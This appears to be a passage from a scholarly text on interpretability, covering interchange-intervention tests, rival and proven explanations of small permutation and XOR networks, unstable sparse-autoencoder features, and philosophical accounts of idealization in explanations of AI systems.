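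The small network that computes "x₁ and x₂" by checking whether H₁ + H₂ is greater than 1.8 shows how the proof works. Take two algorithms for the same task:

- **Algorithm A** stores x₁, then outputs "true" if the stored value and x₂ are both 1.
- **Algorithm B** stores 1 if x₁ and x₂ are equal and 0 if they are not, then outputs "true" if the stored value and x₂ are both 1.

Both algorithms give the correct output for all four inputs, but they make different predictions about swaps. Suppose the base is (0, 1) and we replace the stored value with the one from (0, 0). In algorithm A, the stored value stays 0 and the output is "false". In algorithm B, the two inputs in (0, 0) are equal, so the stored value changes from 0 to 1 and the output becomes "true". A useful test should therefore be able to rule out at least one of them.

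Suppose we number the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) from 1 to 4. Each input produces a different activation, so a map can send each activation to a pair that repeats its input's number. The activation for (0, 0) becomes (1, 1), and the activation for (0, 1) becomes (2, 2). If the first number in each pair represents the stored value, our swap replaces the first number in (2, 2) with the 1 from (1, 1), which produces (1, 2).

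No input produces (1, 2), so we can choose which activation the map turns it back into. We can choose H₁ = H₂ = 0.5, whose sum is below 1.8, to support algorithm A, or H₁ = H₂ = 1, whose sum is above 1.8, to support algorithm B. If we choose a different activation for each of the other eleven mixed pairs in the same way, we can make either algorithm score 100%. The lookup identifies the inputs and we work out what the algorithm would do, so the network only turns the activation we chose into an output.

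The general proof follows the same plan. Because the inputs can be numbered, there are always enough unused activations for all the mixed combinations. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that such a map is an extreme case of overfitting. The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited examples or that a learned map would work on new ones.

### Perfect scores before training

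Sutter and colleagues tested whether researchers could learn such maps in practice, using reversible neural networks as alignment maps. They tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the indirect object task. Their algorithm stores whether the giver is the first or second person named, then outputs the other name. For example, if Juana and Kristi found a mango and Kristi gave it away, the answer is "Juana". Swapping in the stored value from a sentence where the first person is the giver should change the answer to "Kristi".

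Interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% in models of every size with random weights. Two of the trained models, with 31 million and 70 million parameters, never learned the task and scored lower than their random counterparts. The largest model began to do the task at about training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored nearly 100% from before the first step onward. The accuracy of linear maps, by contrast, rose roughly in line with the model's own performance and approached 100% only in the fully trained model.

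The theorem doesn't cover these random models because it assumes that the network already solves the task. Researchers can also expose them simply by running them without any swaps, which shows that they can't do the task. A score that covers only what happens after a swap doesn't show this, so researchers should also report the network's accuracy without swaps, as Sutter and colleagues did.

The learned maps did more than memorise sentences, because they also worked on sentences outside the training data, but many of the names in those sentences could have appeared during training. When Sutter and colleagues used entirely different names for the test, the maps could no longer match the random model to the algorithm, while the trained model still scored 100% with a non-linear map and fairly high with a linear one. The success on random models therefore seems to have depended on familiar names.

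Testing on new inputs may not always reveal that the map, rather than the network, has learned the task. Sutter and colleagues used a small network that receives two pairs of vectors, each vector a list of four numbers. The correct answer is "yes" when the vectors are equal in both pairs or in neither. When the network had random weights, the most complex maps scored over 80% in the best of five runs for an algorithm that checks each pair separately, even on newly generated vectors. The map couldn't have memorised these vectors as it could a set of names, so it had probably learned to compare vectors itself.

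### What linear maps take for granted

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps, which are too simple to compute much of the algorithm themselves. In one experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained networks to use a particular algorithm, so they knew which explanation was correct. The task used three comparisons, P, Q and R, each true if two vectors are equal. One algorithm computes "P and Q" and "Q and R", then checks whether either is true. The other computes "P or R", then checks whether that and Q are both true.

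From the second layer on, linear maps scored about 100% for the algorithm that each network had learned. They scored lower for the other algorithm, about 75% in one network and 65% in the second. With non-linear maps, both algorithms scored close to 100%. Both trained networks solved the task, so checking their ordinary accuracy would not have helped.

But linear maps had an advantage in this experiment because Sutter and colleagues had trained the networks to keep each of the algorithm's values in its own set of neurons, which a linear map can easily find. A network that learns without such guidance might store values differently. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) mentions small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks represented each symbol by the direction of a vector and the symbol's position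 by the vector's length. When a symbol appeared twice, both copies lay along the same line, so no rotation could give each position its own part of the activation.

If a linear map scores badly on a network, a researcher can't tell whether the network lacks the value or stores it non-linearly. Allowing more complex maps would raise the score in either case. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Restricting the test to linear maps makes it informative, but the test then can't show whether the restriction was right. Researchers can easily inherit this idealization from software that offers only linear maps.

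The dilemma also affects conclusions about where a network performs a computation. In the task with four vectors, linear maps scored much lower at the third layer than at the first, while more complex maps scored nearly 100% at all three layers. A researcher who used only linear maps might therefore conclude that the network had finished using the stored comparisons by the third layer.

Sutter and colleagues found it suggestive that the accuracy of linear maps closely followed the language model's own progress, but they could not turn this intuition into an argument. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model on the task, so the maps may also learn part of it themselves. Researchers who use probes have not settled a similar debate about how complex a probe should be. Testing a map on a random network is a partial check. A map that scores well there is too powerful to be informative,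 but one that scores poorly could still have the wrong form for the trained network.

### What else does running an algorithm require?

Philosophers faced this problem with computers and brains before interpretability researchers did. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that simple accounts of computation are trivial because, if any mapping from physical states to a program's states is allowed, even a rock can count as running almost any program. David Chalmers replied that a system's parts must also influence one another as the program requires, including in situations that never arise. Geiger and colleagues regard Sutter and colleagues' theorem as a stronger version of the old argument because it applies even to accounts that impose such causal requirements.

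They accept its conclusion for a minimal notion of implementing an algorithm. In this sense, a network implements an algorithm if some map, however contrived, lets an experimenter change the algorithm's values one at a time and always get the predicted output. But they deny that every such claim explains much. An explanation should also help us predict what a system will do on new inputs, and perhaps after further training.

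Suppose a child can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation, meaning that both pairs match or both differ. We might say the child does this by comparing the items in each pair and then comparing the results. If that is right, the child should also succeed with arrows that point up or down, provided they can tell the arrows apart. If the child fails, we'd conclude that the explanation was wrong or covered only shapes and faces. A lookup table built from the original pictures would make no prediction about arrows.

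Geiger and colleagues argue that an explanation can predict new cases only if the stored values correspond to something the system itself uses. New inputs then lead to the right values without anyone adjusting the map. They think this partly justifies linear maps, because later parts of a network can easily read linearly stored information. They also cite work in which linear maps helped predict whether language models would handle variations on a task. For example, a variation might ask whether a price in Turkish lira, instead of Canadian dollars, lies between two numbers.

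The experiment with new names supports this view, since the random model's apparent algorithm disappeared when the names changed. Geiger and colleagues also write that Sutter and colleagues found the contrived maps strikingly hard to learn, but this is true mainly of one algorithm. That algorithm copies the first vector and never scored much above 50%, and Sutter and colleagues suspect that their map was too small for it. They learned nearly perfect maps for most of the other algorithms.

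Geiger and colleagues know of no value in a large pretrained language model that researchers have shown to be stored non-linearly. But they expect the right restriction to vary with the system and the task, and they don't propose linearity as a general rule. To choose the restriction, researchers would need to know more about how a network learns and which forms of storage its later layers can use.

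## What do rival explanations and formal proofs reveal?

In 2023, two teams trained the same kind of small network on the same task and came to different conclusions about how it worked, each supported by experiments. A year later, a third team found that both explanations were partly right but left out how the neurons work together.

### Multiplying permutations

The network's task was to combine rearrangements. If we number the places of an equilateral triangle's corners 1, 2 and 3, we can rearrange the corners by picking up the triangle and putting it back in the same outline. There are six ways to do this: leaving it as it was, turning it by 120° or 240°, or flipping it over in one of three ways. Doing any two of these operations in succession has the same effect as one of the six. We write xy for doing y and then x. A set of operations that combine like this, each with an inverse that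 undoes it, is a *group*, and mathematicians call the combining "multiplication".

These six operations are also the six ways to rearrange three objects. The two teams worked mainly with rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 of these, so there are 14,400 questions of the form "What is xy?" The network has one hidden layer and gives every possible answer z a score:

score(z) = bias(z) + sum over neurons of u(z) × ReLU(l(x) + r(y))

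For each neuron, the network looks up one number for x and another for y, adds them and applies ReLU, then multiplies the result by an output weight that depends on z.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained this network with representation theory, in which matrices stand for the elements of a group. For the triangle, each operation x has a 2 × 2 matrix ρ(x) that rotates or reflects the plane, and multiplying the matrices for x and y gives the matrix for xy. On their account, the network multiplies the matrices and then compares the result with each possible answer z by computing the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of

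ρ(x)ρ(y)ρ(z⁻¹)

where z⁻¹ is the inverse of z. If z is the right answer, this product is the identity matrix and its trace is 2. For the five wrong answers the trace is 0 or −1, so the right answer scores highest.

Chughtai and colleagues found signs of two representations in their main network for five objects. One uses 4 × 4 matrices, and the other assigns +1 to rearrangements that take an even number of swaps and −1 to those that take an odd number. Together they accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's scores, and keeping only this part of the scores reduced the loss by 70%. Removing the 4 × 4 matrix product from the hidden layer raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, which is worse than guessing at random.

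In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) found no evidence of matrix multiplication apart from the +1 and −1. They explained the network with *cosets*. Sorting the triangle's six operations by where they move the corner in place 1 gives three pairs, each of which is a coset. Sorting them by which corner they bring to place 2 gives three more cosets. For nearly every neuron, the number for x depended almost entirely on which coset x belonged to, and the same was true for y.

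A neuron can use such numbers to test whether xy moves the corner in place 1 to place 2. Suppose the three places have the values 0, −1 and 1. For x, the neuron uses the value of the place whose corner x moves to place 2. For y, it uses minus the value of the place to which y moves the corner in place 1. The total is zero exactly when these two places are the same, which is when xy moves the corner from place 1 to place 2. ReLU also turns negative totals into zero, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed. When either neuron is active, the network can rule out every answer that moves the corner from place 1 to place 2. With enough of these neurons, it can rule out all but one answer.

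Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on permutations of five objects. In 126 of them, deleting every neuron without a coset pattern left the accuracy unchanged. To test the explanation further, they exchanged the numbers for x with those for y, which reduced accuracy to about 1%. Reversing the signs of both sets of numbers did not reduce accuracy, but reversing only one set reduced it to zero. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the loss, which they thought the matrix account did not predict.

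### What both accounts left out

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, re-examined the same networks to reconcile the two accounts. Chughtai and colleagues had recovered the matrix for xy from the hidden layer but treated the step that produces it as a black box. Stander and colleagues had explained when the numbers for x and y cancel, but many sets of numbers cancel in the right cases, and some of them would make a network perform badly. Their account also left the output weights largely unspecified and didn't mention the bias, which was large.

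The missing piece is geometric. Three arrows run from the centre of the triangle to its corners, and the matrices move these arrows onto one another. Wu and colleagues call such a set of arrows a ρ-set. For a chosen direction in the plane, the value of each place is how far its arrow extends in that direction. The neurons use these values for x and y. The output weights come from the same arrows. For the neuron that tests whether a corner moves from 1 to 2, the weight is −1 for answers that make this move and +½ for the others. The full mechanism has a neuron for each of the nine pairs of places, and all nine use the same direction.

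If the chosen direction gives the values 0, −1 and 1, the nine neurons together give the right answer a score of 2. Two wrong answers score 0.5 and the other three score −1. Every pair x and y produces the same six scores, and only which answer gets which score changes. For five objects, the simplest version has five arrows in four-dimensional space and 25 pairs.

This mechanism produces both patterns that the earlier teams had found. The numbers come from matrices acting on arrows, so they fit the matrix account. Two operations that move an arrow to the same place give the same number, so the numbers also fit the coset account. Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron whose numbers have both properties must get them from a set of arrows in this way. Their account also explained why networks learned one 4 × 4 representation much more often than another of the same size, a question Chughtai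 and colleagues had left open. The first representation needs at least five arrows, and therefore 25 neurons, while the second needs at least ten arrows and 100 neurons.

Both earlier teams had found a real pattern in the weights but inferred an algorithm from it too quickly. Chughtai and colleagues assumed that a network containing the matrix product must have multiplied the matrices. Stander and colleagues treated the exact numbers on the cosets as unimportant. These assumptions were hard to see until someone asked how the other team's pattern could also be there.

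The coset interventions hadn't exposed the problem because other mechanisms would have given the same results. Wu and colleagues repeated them on networks trained to add numbers modulo 53, as on a clock with 53 hours. Because 53 is prime, this group can't be divided into useful cosets, so the coset account must be false there. Yet every intervention changed performance in the same direction as before. For instance, exchanging the two sets of numbers reduced accuracy from 99.6% to 3.9%, and replacing ReLU with the absolute value again lowered the loss. Wu and colleagues also explained why the absolute value had this effect in the original networks. ReLU(s) equals s/2 + |s|/2, and the s/2 parts cancel when the network adds up its neurons. Using |s| instead roughly doubles the scores, which makes a network that is already right more confident.

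### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues tested their own account more strictly with a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). If researchers understand how a network works, they should be able to prove that it performs well without trying every input. The researchers write a program that uses the network's weights and the explanation to calculate a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The bound has to hold even if the explanation is false. A good explanation should give a bound close to the true accuracy with a short calculation. Both conditions matter because a program can meet either one without an explanation. It can find the exact accuracy by running the network on every input, or give a valid bound quickly by always returning zero.

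Take a network that is supposed to report the sign of A and computes

Y = A + 0.6B − 0.6C

A and B are each +1 or −1, and C always equals B, so Y always has the right sign. Suppose a researcher's explanation mentions only A. A proof based on that explanation has to allow for the worst possible values of B and C. When A is 1, these are B = −1 and C = 1, which make Y equal to −0.2, the wrong sign. The same happens when A is −1, so the guaranteed accuracy is 0%. The researcher can raise the bound to 100% with a longer proof that checks all four combinations of A and B instead of the two values of A. Or the researcher can notice that B and C cancel, add this to the explanation, and get 100% from two cases.

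An omission therefore leads to a looser bound or a longer proof, even if nobody suspected the omitted part. Causal scrubbing with one donor for both B and C would have missed this omission. Gross and colleagues describe their proofs as a kind of ablation that always uses the most damaging replacement.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers that find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one layer with one attention head and no MLP. The head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and copies what it attends to. The order of the numbers makes almost no difference.

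| Proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Check every sequence | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also use the explanation of the attention head | 70.2% | 2 million |

The second proof is shorter because an attention head outputs a weighted average. If the network gives the right answer on simpler sequences such as 9, 9, 50, 30 and 4, 4, 50, 30, it must also be right on 9, 4, 50, 30, which mixes them and has the same largest and last numbers. The third proof uses the explanation to avoid checking even these simpler sequences one by one. For example, it treats all sufficiently small numbers as if they were as harmful as the worst of them.

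The networks are no less accurate in the third row. The bound is lower partly because the explanation simplifies what they do. Some of the proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of the number attended to. Proofs of the same length tended to give tighter bounds for networks where this assumption was closer to the truth. Gross and colleagues also could not find a short way to check the copying step, and thought this was partly because they did not understand how the weights carry it out.

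A loose bound can also come from many small errors, because a proof has to cover the case where they all push the output in the wrong direction. If 100 parts of a network each contribute an error of +0.1 or −0.1 at random, the total will typically be about 1, but the proof has to allow for 10. Errors grow even faster when matrices are multiplied together. When Gross and colleagues replaced each matrix behind the attention scores with a simple approximation, their bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof no longer guaranteed anything useful.

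Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If so, a researcher could find the whole mechanism and still be unable to prove much about the network. Gross and colleagues suggest estimating the typical error instead of the worst case, but the result would no longer be a guarantee.

### Guarantees for the permutation networks

Wu and colleagues' proof begins with an idealized network that follows the arrow mechanism exactly, with arrows and a direction fitted to the real network's weights. The idealized network produces the same set of scores for every question, so one run is enough to find the right answer's lead. For the triangle, the lead is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. The program then calculates how far the real scores could be from the idealized ones. If each score is off by at most 0.7, the lead can shrink by at most 1.4, and the real network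 must be right. If the scores could be off by 0.8, the lead might disappear, so the proof can't count that question even though the network may still be right.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on rearrangements of five objects. For 45 of these, the arrow account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy, in about a third of the time it took to check every question. The coset account guaranteed only 0% for all 100, and they could not get a useful bound from the matrix account either.

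For about half the networks, the arrow account also guaranteed nothing. Wu and colleagues inspected these networks and found that many did not fit their explanation. In some, the neurons did not all use the same direction, and in others some pairs of arrows were missing. Among the 55 networks without either problem, the average guarantee was 91.7%. All 100 networks had the matrix and coset patterns, so the earlier evidence could not have shown which networks the new account explained. Wu and colleagues say they discovered the gap by trying and failing to prove a bound.

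They are more cautious about treating a failed proof as evidence against the coset account, which does describe something real. Turning an informal explanation into a proof takes judgement, and some of their worst-case assumptions may have been more pessimistic than necessary. They therefore regard a tight bound as strong evidence for an explanation but a loose one as only weak evidence against it. By contrast, the interventions in this case could have refuted an explanation but gave it little support when it passed.

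*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs more generally, as a way to grade any explanation of a network's mechanism for both accuracy and simplicity. However, both of these demonstrations used single-layer networks and tasks with exact right answers. To use the method on a large language model, researchers would need to formally define the behaviour they want to guarantee and keep worst-case errors under control across dozens of layers.

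### How many explanations fit one network?

The matrix and coset accounts turned out to be parts of one explanation, but rival explanations don't always fit together. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute XOR. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each, which made it small enough to test every possible circuit. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 computed XOR perfectly.

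They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are false, 0.4 when one is true and 1 when both are. The neuron computes OR if we count anything above 0.2 as "true", but AND if we set the threshold at 0.7. Both readings fit the neuron, and each allows different readings of later neurons. The 85 circuits averaged 536 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

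Starting from an algorithm did not solve the problem. XOR can be computed as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a", and Méloux and colleagues listed 56 such formulas. They used interchange interventions to search the network for two of them, and found 159 perfectly accurate ways to match the formulas' intermediate values to neurons, including at least one for each formula. Sutter and colleagues' theorem about unlimited alignment maps doesn't explain this result, because these maps only sorted activations into "true" and "false".

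These totals exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because two circuits count separately even if they share most of their neurons, and the same algorithm counts twice if it appears in two places. But a network can't be said to have one mechanism if its intermediate values fit two different formulas equally well. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000. Training one network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. Méloux and colleagues had expected this, because a network that computes more gates has fewer spare neurons.

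Choosing the simplest explanation did not single one out either. Méloux and colleagues ask whether this matters, since any explanation that works may be enough for someone who only wants to predict or control a network. It matters more to someone looking for unknown idealizations, because a researcher who finds one of the 85 circuits will get a perfect score and have no reason to look for the other 84. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests, in which researchers must also justify leaving out the rest of the network. Compact proofs already impose a similar requirement, because every unexplained part can lower the bound.

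### Features that change from run to run

Researchers can produce rival explanations just by retraining a sparse autoencoder from different random weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this for one layer of Llama 3 8B in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. The autoencoders had the same design and training data, but they shared only 30% of their roughly 131,000 features. Paulo and Belrose concluded that the features are a useful way to divide up a network's activations, but not a complete list of what the network uses.

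In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and measured how often each feature reappeared in the other runs. They counted a feature as present in another run if that run had a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but few features were close to this average. Many reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller number in almost none. Paulo and Belrose used a different model and much larger autoencoders, so their figure isn't directly comparable with the 75% average.

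Removing the unstable features damaged the network's predictions less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Their labels more often described fragments of words, while the labels of stable features more often described phrases and meanings. Together, though, the unstable features covered much the same region of the activations in every run, which suggests that they are not just noise.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose one run finds three features with the directions

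(1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1)

and another finds

(⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (⅔, −⅓, ⅔), (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔)

The features from the two runs don't match, since no pair has a cosine similarity above 0.67, but each set can describe every point in the same three-dimensional space. Here the space is a finding about the network, but the individual directions depend on the run. Similarly, when Gerasimov and colleagues used artificial activations whose true features were packed into a few dimensions, their autoencoders found the right region but divided it up differently each time.

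In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) conclude from results like these that researchers should treat it as a hypothesis that neurons, features or circuits are the right units for an explanation, and should look for whatever stays the same across runs and implementations. For example, an algorithm may stay the same even when different components carry it out.

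Repeating a run with new random weights tests only whether the result depends on those weights. Gerasimov and colleagues' 96 main autoencoders all had the same design and training data, and all represented features as directions. Any distortion from these shared choices should appear in every run. For example, the feature that Olah's transcoder learned for a repeated list would probably count as highly stable.

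### Do two networks share an explanation?

It can be hard to tell whether two explanations really disagree. The matrix and coset accounts described overlapping facts in different terms, and it took a third paper to work out how they were related. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to test whether two networks work the same way without describing how either works.

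To test whether two networks work in the same way, researchers make variants of each by altering parts that don't affect the behaviour being studied. A variant should have the same explanation as the original. The researchers then check whether each network's activations are more like those of its own variant or those of the other network. If the two networks work in the same way, either result should be equally likely, and the method gives a score near 1. If each network always resembles its own variant more, the score is 0.

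To check the method, Sun and Toneva designed six procedures for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. Four sort the list, and two look for duplicates by counting. They made 100 networks for each procedure. Pairs of networks with the same procedure got high scores. The average score was 0.43 among all the sorting networks and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks, so the scores also reflected how closely the procedures were related.

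Sun and Toneva then compared models on the indirect object task, for which earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models share one circuit and Pythia models share another. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If this is reliable, researchers could study a small Pythia model and apply the explanation to one many times its size. But Sun and Toneva couldn't fully explain why two pairs of models from different families had unexpectedly high scores. They also relied on the published circuits to decide which parts they could safely alter, so an omission in those circuits could affect the comparison.

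### Agreement among independent models

Scientists in other fields have long used several false models to support one conclusion. The biologist Richard Levins defended this practice in 1966. Models in population biology always simplify, so a result may come from a simplification instead of from nature. Levins argued that if models with different simplifications lead to the same result, the result probably doesn't depend on any one simplification. As he put it, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". In 1981 the philosopher William Wimsatt extended the idea to experiments and measurements, arguing that we should put more trust in what we can detect in several independent ways.

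The argument depends on the models being independent. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that if all the models are false, they may agree only because they share a false assumption. Wimsatt had already discussed such a case. By the late 1970s, biologists had built many mathematical models of natural selection between groups of organisms, and most suggested that this selection was too weak to matter. Michael Wade then pointed out that the models shared assumptions that made group selection weak. One was that migrants from all the groups mix in a single pool before forming new groups, which removes most of the differences between groups. In experiments with flour beetles, Wade had found much stronger effects.

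Interpretability researchers can end up in the same position. Two teams using different software may find the same circuit because both used the same fifteen sentence templates. Several kinds of autoencoder may give the same result because all of them are built to find straight directions. Agreement is stronger evidence when the methods differ in the assumption that might be wrong, but researchers can only arrange this if they know which assumption that is. Disagreement can reveal a problem without that knowledge. For example, ordinary and cross-layer transcoders gave conflicting results on a memorised software licence, which showed that at least one of them was misleading before anyone had settled which.

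### Explanations that nobody has thought of

Researchers usually choose the best of the explanations they have thought of, and the true one may not be among them. The philosopher Kyle Stanford calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), he argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that their evidence supported equally well and that later scientists accepted. Charles Darwin, for instance, believed that parts of a parent's body give off particles that carry their characteristics to the offspring. According to Stanford, Darwin never seriously considered that parent and offspring might be alike because both develop from the same inherited material.

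Stanford's problem can arise even when an experiment could easily decide between two theories, because nobody knows there is a choice to make. It differs from the case in which both theories are known but no evidence could separate them. Méloux and colleagues compare their XOR results to this second case, and mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

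The permutation networks are a small example. In 2023 there were two explanations, and Stander and colleagues took what the matrix account couldn't explain as evidence for cosets. This made sense with only two candidates, but once there was a third, some of that evidence no longer favoured cosets. A common reply to Stanford is that new theories often keep the successful parts of old ones. The arrow account did preserve both earlier patterns, but nobody in 2023 could have said which parts would survive.

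Méloux and colleagues avoided the problem by testing every candidate, which was possible only because their network was tiny and they limited the candidates to logic gates. Compact proofs don't require a list of alternatives, because the program allows for every way the unexplained part of the weights could affect the answer, including ways nobody has described. This is how Wu and colleagues noticed networks that did not fit their account. But a failed proof doesn't supply the missing explanation. Wu and colleagues still don't fully understand the networks whose neurons use different directions, and suspect that training left those networks in a poorer solution by chance.

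## When is a distortion, once found, a fault?

In 2021 the Dutch health institute, RIVM, built a model of how nitrogen pollution spreads. To save computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads travelled no more than 5 km, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. Sullivan contrasts this model with the ideal gas law. Both contain a deliberate falsehood, but the Dutch later removed theirs because it shifted blame from motorways to farms.

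Suppose a nature reserve lies 10 km from a motorway and 10 km from a farm, and receives 4 units of nitrogen from the road and 6 from the farm. If a model ignores road pollution beyond a distance limit of less than 10 km, it attributes 100% of the nitrogen to the farm instead of 60%. But the limit could be harmless to someone who only wants to know how much of the motorway's nitrogen lands within a kilometre of it. Similarly, researchers who discover that their circuit omits a few attention heads know where their explanation is false, but they still have to decide whether to correct it.

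### Distorting what makes no difference

According to the philosopher Michael Strevens, an idealization may distort only what makes no difference to what we want to explain. A model of a gas at low pressure can leave out the forces between molecules, because including them hardly changes the answer. But a model used to determine who caused nitrogen pollution can't distort how far nitrogen from roads travels, because that distance affects the answer.

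On this view, a false model can be better than a more accurate one. The ideal gas law leaves out the forces between molecules, and physicists can see from this that those forces don't matter. A longer equation would obscure that, so physicists have a reason to keep the idealization even when they could easily remove it.

Other philosophers allow more kinds of distortion. Angela Potochnik argues that scientists often distort things that do make a difference, so that they can isolate one pattern among many. Fleisher recounts her example of vampire bats, which have to feed every night. Bats that succeed share regurgitated blood with those that fail. Biologists explain how sharing could evolve by modelling it as a repeated game between two bats, in which sharing pays off in the long run. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Limited resources and the chance reshuffling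 of genes affect which traits spread in real bats, but the biologists leave them out because those effects would hide the effect of sharing.

Strevens and Potochnik could disagree about a circuit. In the indirect object task, two heads lower the score of the right name. If researchers want to explain the size of the network's margin, leaving these heads out breaks Strevens's rule. Potochnik could accept the omission if the researchers wanted to isolate how the other heads copy the name. Both would need to know what question the researchers were asking before judging the circuit.

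### Sullivan's framework

Sullivan turned these ideas into a procedure for judging explanations of AI systems. Researchers first state what the explanation is for. They then describe the kind of idealization they are using and why it suits that purpose. Next, they name the ideals behind it, such as isolating the factors that make a difference, and turn those ideals into rules they can test by experiment. Finally, they check whether the explanation's recipients understand its purpose and limits. The idealization fails if any of these steps is inadequate or doesn't fit the others.

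Sullivan considers three possible rules for Strevens's kind of idealization. Let b be the original model and e the explanation:

- **Same answers:** b(x) = e(x) for every input x.
- **Elimination:** b(X − Y) = b(X), where X is all the features of an input and Y is any set of features that the explanation treats as irrelevant.
- **Probability:** one of the other rules holds with a probability above some threshold.

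Elimination, unlike the first rule, checks whether the explanation has picked out the right features. It is stricter than it looks because Y can be any set of the supposedly irrelevant features. We can also apply it to the parts of a network. An explanation that omits two parts whose effects cancel would fail this test, because removing only one of them changes the output.

Sullivan applied the framework to *feature-importance methods*, which estimate how much each property of an input contributed to a single decision. Two of the best known are LIME and SHAP. To explain why a model rejected a loan application, LIME makes many altered copies of the application, each with a different income or debt, and runs the model on them. It then fits a weighted sum of the properties to the model's outputs, giving the copies closest to the original the most influence, and the weights in that sum show which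 properties mattered.

In a comparison that Sullivan cites, the best method agreed with the original model in just under 85% of cases, and LIME often did worse. Other researchers made LIME and SHAP hide the feature that mattered most. Sullivan concludes that these methods probably distort things that make a difference. However, she knew of no experiment that tested elimination directly, and she assumes that the methods are meant to produce Strevens's kind of idealization.

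A *counterfactual explanation* is a statement such as "You would have got the loan if you had owed €5,000 less." Defenders of these explanations say they can't be false, since they come from running the model. Sullivan replies that somebody still has to choose which of many true statements to show, and that the right choice depends on the purpose. If the applicant's gender was the main reason for the refusal, an explanation of the decision has to mention it. Advice on how to get a loan next time can leave it out, because the applicant can't act on it, but the bank then has to make clear that it is giving advice and not its reasons.

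An omission can also be harmless in an explanation but harmful in advice. Suppose a lending model treats income and time in the current job as separate inputs. "You would have got the loan with a higher income" may be true of the model. But an applicant who follows this as advice and changes jobs to earn more will have spent less time in their current job, so the model may reject them again. Most methods for generating such advice aren't designed to represent these links, which Sullivan counts as a failure.

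As one remedy, Sullivan suggests using several methods with different weaknesses, as chemists use two incompatible models of the chemical bond. For example, attacks designed to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, though attacks on SHAP did affect LIME. But researchers would need a rule for combining conflicting answers, and several explanations at once may confuse people.

### Must explanations of black boxes be wrong?

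In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should stop using black-box models for high-stakes decisions, partly because explanations of them "must be wrong". If a simple explanation reproduced a model's behaviour perfectly, we could use the explanation instead of the model. So if we still need the model, any simple explanation of it must get its behaviour wrong somewhere.

Fleisher calls the resulting worry the rationalization objection and reconstructs it in three premises: the explanation computes something different from the original model, it sometimes gives different answers, and an explanation with both defects probably provides little understanding. Fleisher accepts the first two premises but rejects the third, because the ideal gas law and the bat model have the same defects and still help scientists understand gases and bats.

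Any mistake could be excused this way, so Fleisher describes three signs that a falsehood is a useful idealization. It makes the model simple enough to follow, it flags what doesn't matter by giving it an obviously false value, and it focuses attention on one causal pattern. LIME can do all three. When it explains how a network classified a photograph, it greys out the parts that seem unimportant. In one case, only snow remained. The network had learned to tell wolves from huskies by the background, and LIME revealed this even though it explains the network with a weighted sum, which works nothing like a neural network.

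These signs aren't proof, and Fleisher says they count only when the explanation also makes good predictions. He concedes that existing methods often disagree with one another and that successful uses may be rare. He also agrees with Rudin that people have a strong reason to choose an understandable model when it is about as accurate as the black box. If a lender owes an applicant a justification, it has to give the real reason. Fleisher has shown that a false explanation can provide understanding, but Rudin's argument remains strong for many of the decisions that most concerned her.

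His defence is also weaker for unknown idealizations. Readers can learn from a falsehood what doesn't matter only if they recognise it as false. Someone who doesn't know that an attribution graph freezes attention patterns may see no arrow from a word and conclude that the word had no influence. Sullivan similarly attributes much of the ideal gas law's success to its users knowing where it is false. Researchers can therefore sometimes repair an explanation just by finding the hidden assumption and telling readers about it.

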